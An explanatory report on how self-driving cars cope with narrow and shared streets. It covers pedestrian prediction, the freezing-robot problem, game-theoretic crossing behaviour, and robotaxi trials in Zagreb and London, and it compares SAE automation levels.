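In one remaining failure, a cyclist turned into a one-way street, met an oncoming vehicle and pulled over to let it pass, which none of the networks predicted. The same situation could arise in the old-town lane.

Prutsch and Possegger improved the predictions in another way, by adding walkways, crossings and drivable areas to a network that had previously received only lanes. Their results in Delft show how much uncertainty is left:

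| Road user | Average error of the best of ten predicted paths | Cases in which all ten paths were more than 0.5 m off at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.25 m | 40% |
| Cyclists | 0.56 m | 79% |
| Vehicles | 0.41 m | 70% |

Choosing the best of ten predicted paths afterwards overstates the software's accuracy, because a car in the street has no way to tell in advance which of the ten will be right. When only the network's top-ranked path counted, the average error was 0.95 metres, and the error after three seconds was 1.89 metres. Such a prediction is not accurate enough to guide a car past someone with 35 centimetres to spare.

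A slow car, however, doesn't need to predict so far ahead to be safe. It stops within 0.9 seconds at 10 km/h and within 1.7 seconds at 30 km/h. It can therefore avoid most collisions by predicting only the next second, in which a pedestrian has little time to do anything surprising. The car needs the longer predictions to make progress, for example to decide whether a gap between two groups will still be there when it arrives.

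### The robot that freezes

Better predictions alone won't always get the car moving. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot" problem in dense crowds, where the planning software rejects every way forward as unsafe. They concluded that errors and uncertainty in predicting individual people contribute little to the problem.

A self-driving car may stop unnecessarily if its software ignores how people react to the car. Suppose four people are walking side by side towards it where the lane is 4.8 metres wide and has no parked cars. The software predicts that each person will walk straight on, as they would if the street were empty. The car needs a gap of 2.1 metres, so the software finds no safe path and the car stops. A more accurate prediction of where each person would walk in an empty street would give the same result. In reality, two people would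 probably move to each side, leaving 2.1 metres for the car and about 1.35 metres for each pair.

The remedy is to predict everyone together, including the car. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, argue that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates human cooperation, and they developed a method called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth curves, which here are possible paths. In outline, the probability of a combination of paths is proportional to

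*ψ* · *P*(car) · *P*(person 1) · … · *P*(person *n*)

Each *P* is the probability of one path on its own. The factor *ψ* is close to 1 if everyone keeps their distance and close to 0 if any two of them would be in the same place at the same time. Each of the four people in the lane is most likely to walk straight on, but if the car drives on as well, *ψ* makes that combination almost impossible. A combination in which they move aside and the car drives slowly through the middle scores better, so the software has a path to follow.

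The method depends on people cooperating. A toddler, a blind man or a teenager looking at a phone may not move aside, and a car can do much more harm than a small robot. A sensible design would use expected cooperation to choose the car's path but not its speed. If the car can always stop within the free space in front of it, wrongly expecting a toddler to move aside delays it by only a few seconds.

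### Would people step in front of a car that always stops?

Pedestrians may take advantage of a car they trust to stop. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted, and it follows the law, so people can walk out in front of it whenever they like, as long as it has enough distance to brake.

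Stepping out in front of a car makes sense only if the car stops very reliably. Let *s* be the seconds someone saves by stepping out, *C* the harm of being hit, also measured in seconds, and *p* the probability that the car fails to stop. Stepping out is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*s* > *pC*, or *p* < *s*/(*s* + *C*). If stepping out saves 10 seconds and being hit counts as 10 million, the threshold is about one in a million. Few people would trust an unknown driver to be that reliable, but they might trust a car that has stopped for them every day for a year.

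In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares riding in a self-driving car to driving through crowds of unsupervised five-year-olds. This is hardly an objection to using the cars in a *woonerf*, where children are already allowed to play in the street. Millard-Ball says planners could either maintain traffic speeds with fences and stricter enforcement, or give more streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge of the district.

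A third response is to make the car less predictable. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) works out how a car and a pedestrian should behave if each can judge the other only by position. In its model, Sequential Chicken, the two approach the point where their paths cross. At every turn, each moves either one square (slow) or two (fast). Each loses time when delayed, and a collision counts as a fixed number of seconds lost for both. The model works backwards from the crossing point to find the Nash equilibrium, which here gives each side a probability of going slow at every distance.

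The car and the pedestrian both become more likely to yield as they get closer. But the probability of a collision cannot fall to zero, because if the car always yielded, the pedestrian would have no reason to yield.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested who goes first when a pedestrian and a real autonomous vehicle cross paths. Each of 27 people crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle drove at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could cut the power. To slow the pedestrians down, the researchers had them put one foot on every floor tile. When the two would otherwise have collided, the pedestrian went first 57 percent of the time and the vehicle 43 percent.

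The vehicle therefore didn't freeze, and people yielded more often as they got closer to it, much as the model predicts. In the best fit, however, a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. People may have been reacting to an invasion of their personal space rather than to danger. If so, a car could discourage them from stepping out just by coming uncomfortably close. The simpler explanation is that nobody was afraid of a vehicle moving well below walking pace. The person on board had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing whether the vehicle would stop.

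A manufacturer would struggle to defend a car programmed to accept an occasional collision so that people give way to it. Creeping forward has some of the same effect with much less risk. At 3 km/h, a car with the values used above stops within half a metre, and people can see that it is making its way through. Human drivers do much the same in crowded streets.

### What people do in the street

Survey evidence supports Millard-Ball's prediction. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises an Australian survey of 493 people by Zhao and colleagues. Respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of cars with human drivers, and thought doing so was less dangerous. *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) adds some support from video of Norwegian shuttles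 in ordinary traffic, which showed other road users overtaking them dangerously or failing to give way.

Experiments with a hidden driver suggest otherwise. In *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), a man dressed as a car seat drove a car labelled as autonomous around the Stanford campus. The team filmed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or a roundabout. Of the 30 they interviewed, 24 had noticed no driver and 26 believed the car was driving itself. Most people still crossed as they normally would. Only two clearly walked around the car to avoid it, both on a day when the driver deliberately started moving again just as people were about to cross.

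These people neither feared the car nor took advantage of it. Some said they had kept an eye on it while crossing, which suggests they weren't certain it would stop. But most had probably never encountered such a car before, and a single encounter cannot test Millard-Ball's argument, which is about what people do once they have learned that the car always stops.

More recent experiments suggest why surveys and observations disagree. Lee and Domeyer review 15 studies in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*. In one of them, only 30 percent of cyclists noticed unprompted that a car had no visible driver, but the figure rose to 98 percent when the researchers asked about it. Researchers who tell participants about automated vehicles beforehand tend to find that people behave differently towards them, while those who don't often find no difference. People answering a survey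 know what kind of car the questions are about, so surveys probably exaggerate the effect on a street where nobody is paying attention to the kind of car.

Self-driving cars may not always yield, either. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for The Washington Post, recorded more than a dozen Waymo taxis in one week that did not stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Pedestrians who know this have a reason to hesitate, so such cars are less likely to get stuck. Fowler objected that the law protects him whatever the software predicts, which is a reasonable objection and would be even stronger in a *woonerf*.

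On balance, people do not seem to take advantage of self-driving cars just because the cars drive themselves. It is still unclear whether they would learn to, but they might on a small street where the same dozen residents meet the same taxi every morning.

### Lights, displays and eye contact

Developers have proposed lights or screens on the outside of the car to replace eye contact. Such signals would matter more in an unmarked street than at a zebra crossing, because people have more to work out between them when no markings show who goes first. According to Lee and Domeyer, an American study of real traffic found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged signals in both directions in 60 percent of encounters, and did so least while moving at zebra crossings and stop signs.

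In a study reviewed by Lee and Domeyer, Lau and colleagues tested displays on automated vehicles in a virtual shared street. Some vehicles had no display, some showed only that they were driving themselves, and some also signalled that they were yielding. People started to cross earliest and felt safest when they saw the yielding signal. The researchers then had vehicles show that signal without yielding, and 3 of the 31 participants stepped out unsafely. Nobody did so when a vehicle that failed to yield had no display or showed only that it was driving itself.

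With so few participants, the true share could be between about 2 and 26 percent, but even the lower figure would be too high for a street full of people. Such a contradiction could arise even if the display works properly. If the car signals that it is yielding to a woman on its left, a cyclist on its right may think the signal is for him. The software may also revise its plan after the light has come on.

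According to Lee and Domeyer's summary, the International Organization for Standardization recommends that a car's external display match the car's movement and use no more than three messages. The guidance leaves open whether cars need displays. Rothenbücher and colleagues doubted that they do, since the car in their study gave no signals and people coped well. They suggested that pedestrians are used to not seeing the driver, because they often can't at night.

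Movement is the more important signal, but it can also be ambiguous. In a simulator study of pedestrians and human drivers that Lee and Domeyer describe, drivers moved sideways away from a pedestrian when they were not going to yield, and towards the pedestrian when they were. In Li's experiment with two cars at a bottleneck, moving aside signalled that a driver was yielding and helped the other driver to go first. If a self-driving car in the old-town lane pulls to the right for an oncoming van, a pedestrian on the left may conclude that the car will not yield to them. Slowing down early is safer because it means much the same to everyone.

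### Slow shuttles that brake hard

*Evaluating safety performance of automated shuttles through hard braking analysis* covers low-speed shuttles in daily service across ten European towns and districts in the SHOW project, including Karlsruhe, Graz and Linköping. The shuttles braked hard 4,820 times in 1,796 daily records, or about 2.7 times per record. This is a lot for slow vehicles, and it is a problem for standing passengers. But the count doesn't distinguish braking for a child from braking for no reason. Pokorny and colleagues also saw unexpected, abrupt stops in Norway and considered them potentially risky.

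Crashes are a poor measure here because there are so few. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) notes that researchers could do little more than basic statistics with shuttle trials, since critical situations are rare at low speeds. It also finds that models of how people and vehicles interact are much less developed for shared streets than for crossings. It uses people's gaze, measured in virtual reality, to help predict where they will walk.

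When a self-driving car stops, people cannot tell whether it is letting them through or has stopped for some other reason. *Walking with Robots* (2026) calls this the "halting problem". If people wait to find out while the car is waiting for them, the street is blocked. The study also points out that robots in public places often get through only because people clear the way for them. A shuttle's average speed may therefore depend a good deal on the patience of the people around it.

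Trams can run through pedestrian areas partly because they generally have priority there and partly because the rails show everyone where they will go. However, they need a long distance to brake and cannot steer around anyone. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) recreated this situation with an automated vehicle on a fixed track and tested how people responded to a warning that they were in its way. It concluded that safety measures from other settings can be adapted to shared streets with trams. A taxi in a *woonerf* couldn't use such warnings in the same way, because people have priority over it there.

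*Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) used virtual reality to test shared automated vehicles driving through a pedestrian area. Participants did not object to the vehicles, and some thought the vehicles could have gone faster when few people were around. The study did not settle how to keep pedestrians from constantly bringing such vehicles to a halt, but it suggests that signs, road markings and fixed stopping points might help.

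## Where have self-driving cars been tried on European streets, and on which kinds?

London is the second European city, after Zagreb, where Uber offers self-driving taxis, according to Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026). Both services started with a person in the driver's seat on every paid trip. In Zagreb, invited passengers have also ridden with the driver's seat empty.

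Both cities have streets much like the old-town lane. It is harder to find out how often the cars use them, because the operators publish service areas, total distances and customer ratings but do not break down the driving by type of street.

### Zagreb with an operator on board

Verne, a Croatian company co-founded by the car entrepreneur Mate Rimac, began carrying paying passengers in Zagreb on 8 April 2026. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, supplies the driving system. HINA's *Zagreb first in Europe to introduce robotaxi service, says AFP* (2026) reports that a month later ten cars were serving about 300 selected customers at €1.99 a ride, and another 4,000 people were on the waiting list. The cars operated in the city centre, in parts of Novi Zagreb and around the airport.

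Novi Zagreb is mostly post-war housing blocks and wide avenues, so narrow streets are more likely in the centre. The centre includes the regular grid of the Lower Town as well as the steep lanes of the medieval Upper Town, so a service could cover much of the centre without entering those lanes.

AFP's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026) describes a mostly smooth ride with one sudden stop, when an oncoming vehicle veered into the wrong lane. The operator never had to take over. The car reacted correctly, but the other driver had a lane to return to, whereas in the old-town lane one of the two vehicles would have had to back up.

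Filip Cindrić, who runs Verne's operations in Croatia, told AFP that most rides needed no intervention and that the company had recorded no collisions over tens of thousands of kilometres. "Most" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent, and it would help to know where operators took over on the rest.

By September, the fleet had driven more than 200,000 km and completed thousands of trips, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5, according to *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* (Sia, 2026). The early ratings came from people who had signed up for a new service and paid very little for it. They show that customers liked the rides, but not that the cars drove well in difficult places.

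The distance is more useful, but only with a breakdown by street. If 1 percent of it was in lanes like the one in the example, the cars drove 2,000 km there. That would equal 10,000 passes through a lane 200 metres long, which would be a serious test. But the published total would be the same if the cars had avoided such lanes entirely.

Uber added the cars to its app in August. A licensed operator stays on board during this phase, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb*.

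### Zagreb without an operator

On 10 September 2026, Verne and Pony.ai began test rides in Zagreb with nobody in the driver's seat. According to their press release, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), the rides are a European first and are open only to invited passengers on a 22 km route.

Driverless taxis in Zagreb run on a route between the Buzin business zone and the airport (Matanović, 2026, *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*). The driving system makes every driving decision, and Verne's staff monitor the cars remotely. Customers cannot book these rides in Verne's or Uber's app.

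Matanović names the two ends of the route but not the roads between them. *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) calls the starting point a central business district, but Buzin is on the southern edge of the city, on the same side as the airport. Buzin and the airport are less than 10 km apart in a straight line, so the 22 km may include the return trip. A car can travel between an office district and an airport on main roads with painted lanes, without going near the old town. This makes the route a sensible place to start, but the trial is weak evidence about narrow or shared streets.

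Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026) reports that the companies planned to extend the driverless area over the following months until it covered Verne's whole operating area, which Alvarez puts at more than 100 square kilometres. That area includes the city centre, so the extension would be a much harder test than the airport route if the cars also use the small streets there.

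### London with a licensed driver

Uber and Wayve launched their London service on 3 September 2026. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). The service had 12 cars at the launch, alongside 45,000 licensed drivers on the app (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). Customers who order an ordinary Uber may be offered one of these cars at no extra cost and can refuse it.

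The cars can go anywhere in London except its airports. This is much more ambitious than a fixed route, because a taxi that picks people up at home must often use residential streets. Many of these have parked cars on both sides and room for only one moving car between them.

Wayve can cover such a large area partly because its driving model doesn't rely on traditional high-definition maps (Uber, 2026), so nobody has to map every side street before the first trip. Reuters photographed one of the cars on a residential street during a demonstration in June.

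Wayve's cars also have a person behind the wheel. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars have private hire licences, which require a licensed driver to sit there and remain legally responsible. The driver can take over if the car gets into difficulty between two rows of parked cars, so although passengers can go "anywhere in London", the software may not drive the whole way.

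In CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026), Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times as much roadwork. These figures support his point that London is busy, but they don't measure how often his cars meet another vehicle where there is room for only one.

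### What journalists saw on board

*Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) reports that on a test run in February, a Wayve car avoided cyclists and people crossing the road at random, and got past roadworks on a congested street.

Accounts from around the launch differ on where the supervising drivers kept their hands. In The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), the driver kept his hands in his lap. A Bloomberg reporter whom Popa cites saw hands hovering over the steering wheel, and a photograph in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to take over. The difference matters in a narrow street because, at 24 km/h, a car travels another 3.3 metres if the driver takes half a second longer to reach the wheel.

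The most relevant report is a London cab driver's account in The Irish Times of two autonomous cars that met face to face on a one-lane road and stayed there until their safety drivers took over. Game theory predicts this deadlock for two cautious drivers. The account is second-hand, and cab drivers have reason to dislike the competition, so it can't show how common such meetings are. If it is accurate, however, the problem has already happened outside simulation. Without safety drivers, the cars would have needed help from a control centre or from someone sent to move them.

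The technology has improved. In the BBC's *London's driverless revolution*, a correspondent recalls riding in a self-driving car on the A3, a main road, ten years earlier. The car failed to recognise a road sweeper and accelerated into it, and the safety driver had to intervene. Another test car, near the O2 Arena, had battery problems and kept breaking down. The correspondent found a recent ride with Wayve very different.

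But press rides are a small sample. If drivers had to take over on one trip in 20, there would still be a 74 percent chance that none of six reporters taking one trip each would see a takeover. A count of takeovers per thousand trips, sorted by type of street, would be far more informative than more press rides through Westminster.

### Waymo is still testing in London

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in the United States. In October 2025, it announced plans for a fully driverless London service in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo to Launch Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in London in 2026* (2025). The test area was to cover 259 square kilometres, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025). That is about a sixth of Greater London.

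Waymo's staff first drove the cars manually for tens of thousands of miles on London roads. The company used this experience to train its system in a simulated London, and also tested the cars on a closed course. On 14 April 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that the cars had begun to drive themselves on public roads, with trained specialists behind the wheel.

FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride*, a page on a forecasting site, reports that as of late November every London test since April had had a specialist or safety driver on board, and Waymo still had no permit for a driverless service. Waymo's website said at the time that it was not yet offering commercial rides. The Irish Times also lists Baidu, a Chinese technology company, among those testing in London without passengers.

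London's test area of 259 square kilometres must contain many narrow residential streets. As with Zagreb, the area's size doesn't show whether the cars have driven on them or how often the specialist had to help.

### How a car avoids a hard street

An operator first decides which parts of a city to serve. Marko Pejković, Verne's chief executive, told AFP that the company adds each new zone only after detailed validation. An operator can also exclude individual streets within a zone.

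Navigation software makes it easy for an operator to control which streets its cars use. The software treats a city as a network of street sections, gives each section a number that usually reflects the expected travel time, and looks for the route with the lowest total. The operator can close a street by removing it from the network, or raise its number so that cars use it only when the alternative is much worse.

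A reasonable penalty would include the risk of getting stuck. The expected time for a street is then

*T* = *L*/*v* + *p*₁*D*₁ + *p*₂*D*₂

where *L* is its length and *v* the car's speed. The car meets an oncoming vehicle with probability *p*₁ and loses *D*₁ seconds by backing out. It gets stuck completely with probability *p*₂ and loses *D*₂ seconds until somebody moves it.

Suppose the old-town lane is 200 metres long and the car drives through it at 10 km/h, which takes 72 seconds. The detour is 900 metres on a wider street and takes 108 seconds at 30 km/h. On one trip in ten through the lane, the car meets an oncoming vehicle and loses a minute, which adds 6 seconds on average. On one trip in a hundred, it gets stuck for half an hour, which adds another 18 seconds. The lane then takes 96 seconds on average, which is still faster than the detour.

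The result changes if the operator also counts the half hour that a delivery van's driver loses behind the stuck taxi. This adds 18 seconds, bringing the total to 114, and the detour becomes the better choice. The choice therefore depends on whose time the operator counts, since the passenger would prefer the lane and the van driver would prefer the detour.

A detour doesn't help when the passenger lives in a small lane, but the operator can move the pick-up point to the nearest suitable street. On a 5 km trip with 100 metres of lane at each end, only 4 percent of the distance is in lanes, and moving both stops to the main road reduces that to zero. The service area on the map and the number of trips stay the same, but the cars no longer drive the hardest part of the journey.

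If a service has a driver on board, the driver can also steer through a difficult stretch by hand, and the trip still counts as completed. Any figure for completed trips therefore needs to come with the distance the human drove.

Operators have good reason to avoid difficult streets, since a taxi service works badly if its cars get stuck. But this makes their results less useful to people who live on those streets, because they collect less data where the driving is harder for the car.

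The engineers of the 2013 Mercedes published more about where their car got stuck than the operators of 2026 do.

### Slow shuttles in an old town

Some earlier trials used the kind of street that a taxi operator might avoid. In June 2016, the Swiss bus company PostBus began running two small electric shuttles through the old town of Sion, in the south-west of the country. They carried the public along a short route through narrow streets and pedestrian areas, at no more than 20 km/h and with an attendant on board.

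The shuttles followed a path that engineers had programmed. When a delivery van blocked it, the shuttle stopped, and the attendant had to steer around the van by hand. In September 2016, one shuttle hit the open tailgate of a parked van. Nobody was hurt. Tailgates that stick out into the road at bumper height or above are common in old towns, so a self-driving car there has to detect them.

The trial in Sion therefore showed early on that a vehicle can drive itself through an old town if it goes slowly, keeps to one route and has someone on board to help it past obstacles. A self-driving taxi, however, has to choose its own way around a van, and it may have to enter streets it has never driven before.

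### Other European projects

Matanović reports that Waymo is preparing to operate without drivers in Munich and London. Verne was in talks with 11 cities in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the Middle East in May, according to HINA. Nordqvist reports that Pony.ai and Uber plan to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, with no date for reaching that number.

Several projects elsewhere were under way or in preparation by the end of 2025. MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was testing self-driving vans in Hamburg and working with the public transport authority in Oslo. The Chinese developer WeRide supplied the technology for a trial in the Furttal, a valley of small towns and villages near Zurich, while Baidu and PostBus were preparing a service in eastern Switzerland. WeRide was also working with the Flemish bus company De Lijn in Leuven, and Pony.ai with the coach company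 Emile Weber in Luxembourg. In March 2025, Renault and WeRide had carried members of the public around central Barcelona in a self-driving minibus for a few days.

Central Barcelona has broad avenues with several lanes, whereas the villages of the Furttal are closer to the example in this respect. Leuven has cobbled lanes in its old centre, but a bus route through the city can easily avoid them. It is therefore hard to tell from the city alone which streets a vehicle has driven on, and even a bus line has to be checked stop by stop.

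### Tokyo has the same streets and the same drivers

In much of residential Tokyo, the streets have no centre line or raised pavement, people walk and cycle beside the cars, and two cars can barely pass. A driverless service that covered these neighbourhoods would be good evidence that driverless cars could work in European old towns.

The projects in Tokyo are at much the same stage as those in London. Insurance Journal reports that Waymo collected data there in 2025 with human drivers at the wheel, working with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app Go. The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* says that the pilot by Wayve, Nissan and Uber is also supervised. Waymo and Wayve, both active in London, therefore have experience of Tokyo's small streets, but these projects don't yet show that a car can manage such streets with nobody ready to take the wheel.

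The table compares the European trials for which the most detail is available.

| Trial | Start | Who is in the car to take over | Who can ride | Route or area | Kinds of street | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verne and Pony.ai, Zagreb, paid service | 8 April 2026 | Safety operator | Verne customers, and Uber customers since August | More than 100 km², including the centre | City streets, share of narrow or unmarked ones unpublished | More than 200,000 km by September, rated 4.7 out of 5 |
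| Verne and Pony.ai, Zagreb, driverless tests | 10 September 2026 | Nobody, but staff monitor remotely | Invited passengers | 22 km, business zone to airport | Probably main roads for the most part | None separate from the paid service |
| Uber and Wayve, London | 3 September 2026 | Licensed driver | Uber customers | All of London except airports | Includes residential streets, share unpublished | Reporters' accounts, no takeover rate |
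| Waymo, London | 14 April 2026 | Trained specialist | No public rides | 259 km² planned | Unpublished | No driverless rides by late November |
| PostBus, Sion | June 2016 | Attendant | The public | Short fixed route | Narrow old-town streets and pedestrian areas | Up to 20 km/h, manual steering around obstacles, one minor collision in September 2016 |

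## Which levels have today's systems reached?

By December 2026, cars at Levels 2 and 4 were carrying people around cities every day. Mercedes had withdrawn the best-known Level 3 system, and nobody had a Level 5 car. The table applies SAE International's definitions to the main systems.

| System | Who has to watch or take over | SAE level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Assisted Driving, private cars | The driver, all the time | 2 | In use in some European countries |
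| Mercedes Drive Pilot | The user, when the car asks | 3 | Dropped from the S-Class in January 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | The user, when the car asks | 3 | Introduced in Germany in 2024 |
| Waymo, United States | Nobody, though remote staff advise | 4 | In service |
| Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, driverless taxis in China | Nobody on board | 4 | In service |
| Tesla Robotaxi with an empty driver's seat | Nobody on board, though remote staff can drive slowly | 4, if the car can always reach a safe stop by itself | In service |
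| Uber and Wayve, London | A licensed driver | 4, as a product under development | Supervised trial |

### Level 2: Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's system steers, brakes, turns at junctions and can drive a whole trip across a city while the driver watches. Tesla used to sell it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the change to regulators' concerns about the old name.

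The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined the system for more than a year and a half before approving it, and says a car with it is not self-driving. Drivers don't have to hold the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. If they keep looking away, the car warns them and eventually locks them out of the system for a while. RDW also says the American and European versions aren't comparable, so a video of a Tesla driving well in Texas is weak evidence of how one would drive in Utrecht.

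Faisal reports that nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

Some people think the system belongs at a higher level. Shahan (2026), in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*, quotes a Wall Street analyst who claims it has "effectively achieved Level 4 autonomy (at least in most conditions)". The argument is based on the car's behaviour, since on many trips the driver does nothing and a passenger in the back seat couldn't tell the trip from a robotaxi ride. J3016 gives this some support. A note on Level 2 describes such features as capable of only limited watching and responding, and a car that handles everything on a trip across town seems to do more than that.

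But SAE International says its summary of the levels gives minimum, not maximum, capabilities. A feature can do more than Level 2 requires and still be at Level 2. It moves up only when the manufacturer designs it so that the driver may stop watching, and Tesla hasn't done that for private cars.

The analyst's "most conditions" also falls far short of Level 4. Suppose an owner has driven 5,000 km without stepping in once. This shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system needs help less often than about once in 1,700 km. Someone who drives 12,000 km a year could still face about seven such moments a year, and one of them might be a child running out from between parked cars. A Level 4 car has to handle all of them without help, even if the person in the driver's seat is asleep.

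Shahan quotes a reader, Steve Shaw, who calls the system "L2++" because the driver must be ready to intervene at any instant, sometimes without warning. Shaw concedes that it may be close to Level 3 on a divided highway in good weather. SAE doesn't recognise the plus signs, but Shaw describes the driver's job correctly.

SAE assigns a prototype the level of the product its developers are aiming for, but this rule does not make Tesla's customer cars Level 4. One could argue that it does, because Tesla has long said that these cars will one day drive unsupervised, which would make each of them a Level 4 prototype with its driver as the safety operator. However, the rule refers to the design of the production feature, and the feature that Tesla sells today is designed for a driver to supervise. An update that let the driver sleep would introduce a new feature at a new level.

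### Level 3: Mercedes steps back

Nobody disputes that Mercedes' Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system. While it was on, the driver could watch a film, as Carscoops describes, and had to take over only when the car signalled. Carscoops gives the system's top speed as 95 km/h in Germany and 60 km/h in the United States. Particle.news' *Mercedes-Benz Pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, Refocuses on City-Capable Level 2 Assist* lists the other conditions, including a mapped highway, daylight, clear weather, readable lane lines and often a vehicle ahead to follow.

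BMW's equivalent, Personal Pilot L3, came to Germany in 2024 in the 7 Series. It drove on motorways at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark. Buyers could easily confuse it with a separate BMW system that RDW mentions as an example of approved driver assistance. That system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but they still have to watch the road, so it is at Level 2.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS, the S-Class's electric counterpart, to lose it too. Particle.news cites middling demand and high costs as the reasons, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites problems with suppliers.

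A rough calculation shows why demand was weak. American buyers paid about $2,500 a year. If an owner drives 300 hours a year, and 20 of those hours are on a suitable highway in slow traffic, daylight and dry weather, each hour of looking away costs $125. Mercedes' new supervised system costs $3,950 for three years, or about $1,300 a year. It also works in cities, so the owner could use it for nearly all 300 hours, at less than $5 an hour.

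Mercedes is still pursuing Level 3. According to WardsAuto, its engineers are developing a version for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and testing a Level 4 robotaxi prototype in Abu Dhabi. The faster Level 3 version would cover ordinary motorway driving instead of mostly traffic jams. If that raised the owner's use from 20 hours to 100, the old price would come to $25 an hour, which a commuter who can work in the car might gladly pay. But the handover would be harder, because a car at 130 km/h travels 360 metres in ten seconds, and the system has to manage whatever happens over that distance while the user gets ready to drive.

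Mercedes' move from Level 3 to Level 2 brings it closer to a system for unmarked streets. Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, needed lane lines and a motorway, so nobody could have used it in the old-town lane. The new system is at least meant for towns, although the driver has to watch the road.

### Level 4: taxis with an empty driver's seat

Waymo's American service is the clearest example of Level 4. Its passengers take no part in the driving, and its cars are limited to certain areas, which Level 4 allows. The service was expanding to 15 cities in August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and its cars have driven more than 200 million miles (320 million km) autonomously.

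Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run taxis in several Chinese cities with nobody at the wheel, and by the same reasoning these are Level 4. If Pony.ai designed one feature for all its rides in Zagreb, its level is the same whether or not an operator is on board.

Tesla's taxis are harder to judge. The company uses the Model Y, an ordinary production car, in most of its cities. In Austin and Dallas it also uses the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). In the San Francisco Bay Area, a driver supervises every car because of California's rules.

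This mixture makes Tesla's totals hard to interpret. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car by late July and more than one million by 3 September, an average of about 16,000 miles a day between those dates. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. If all of these were unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged 100,000 miles a day since September, six times the earlier rate.

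Driving 10 million miles without supervision would take a lot of cars, and Tesla had only 34 in Houston in late October, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). The total therefore probably includes supervised driving, though Kothari found in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had not made this clear. In June, Shaw had predicted that Tesla would soon boast of 10 million miles without mentioning that most of them had a human driver.

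A car without a steering wheel may be Level 3 rather than Level 4. Since 2021, J3016 has allowed for a driverless Level 3 car whose fallback-ready user sits elsewhere and takes over by radio link. Determining a robotaxi's level therefore requires knowing what its remote staff do.

### Do remote staff make a robotaxi less than Level 4?

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their vehicles remotely. All seven refused to disclose how often people give this help, according to his office's report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report argues that vehicles which often need help still rely heavily on humans, and that this undermines the companies' claims about autonomy.

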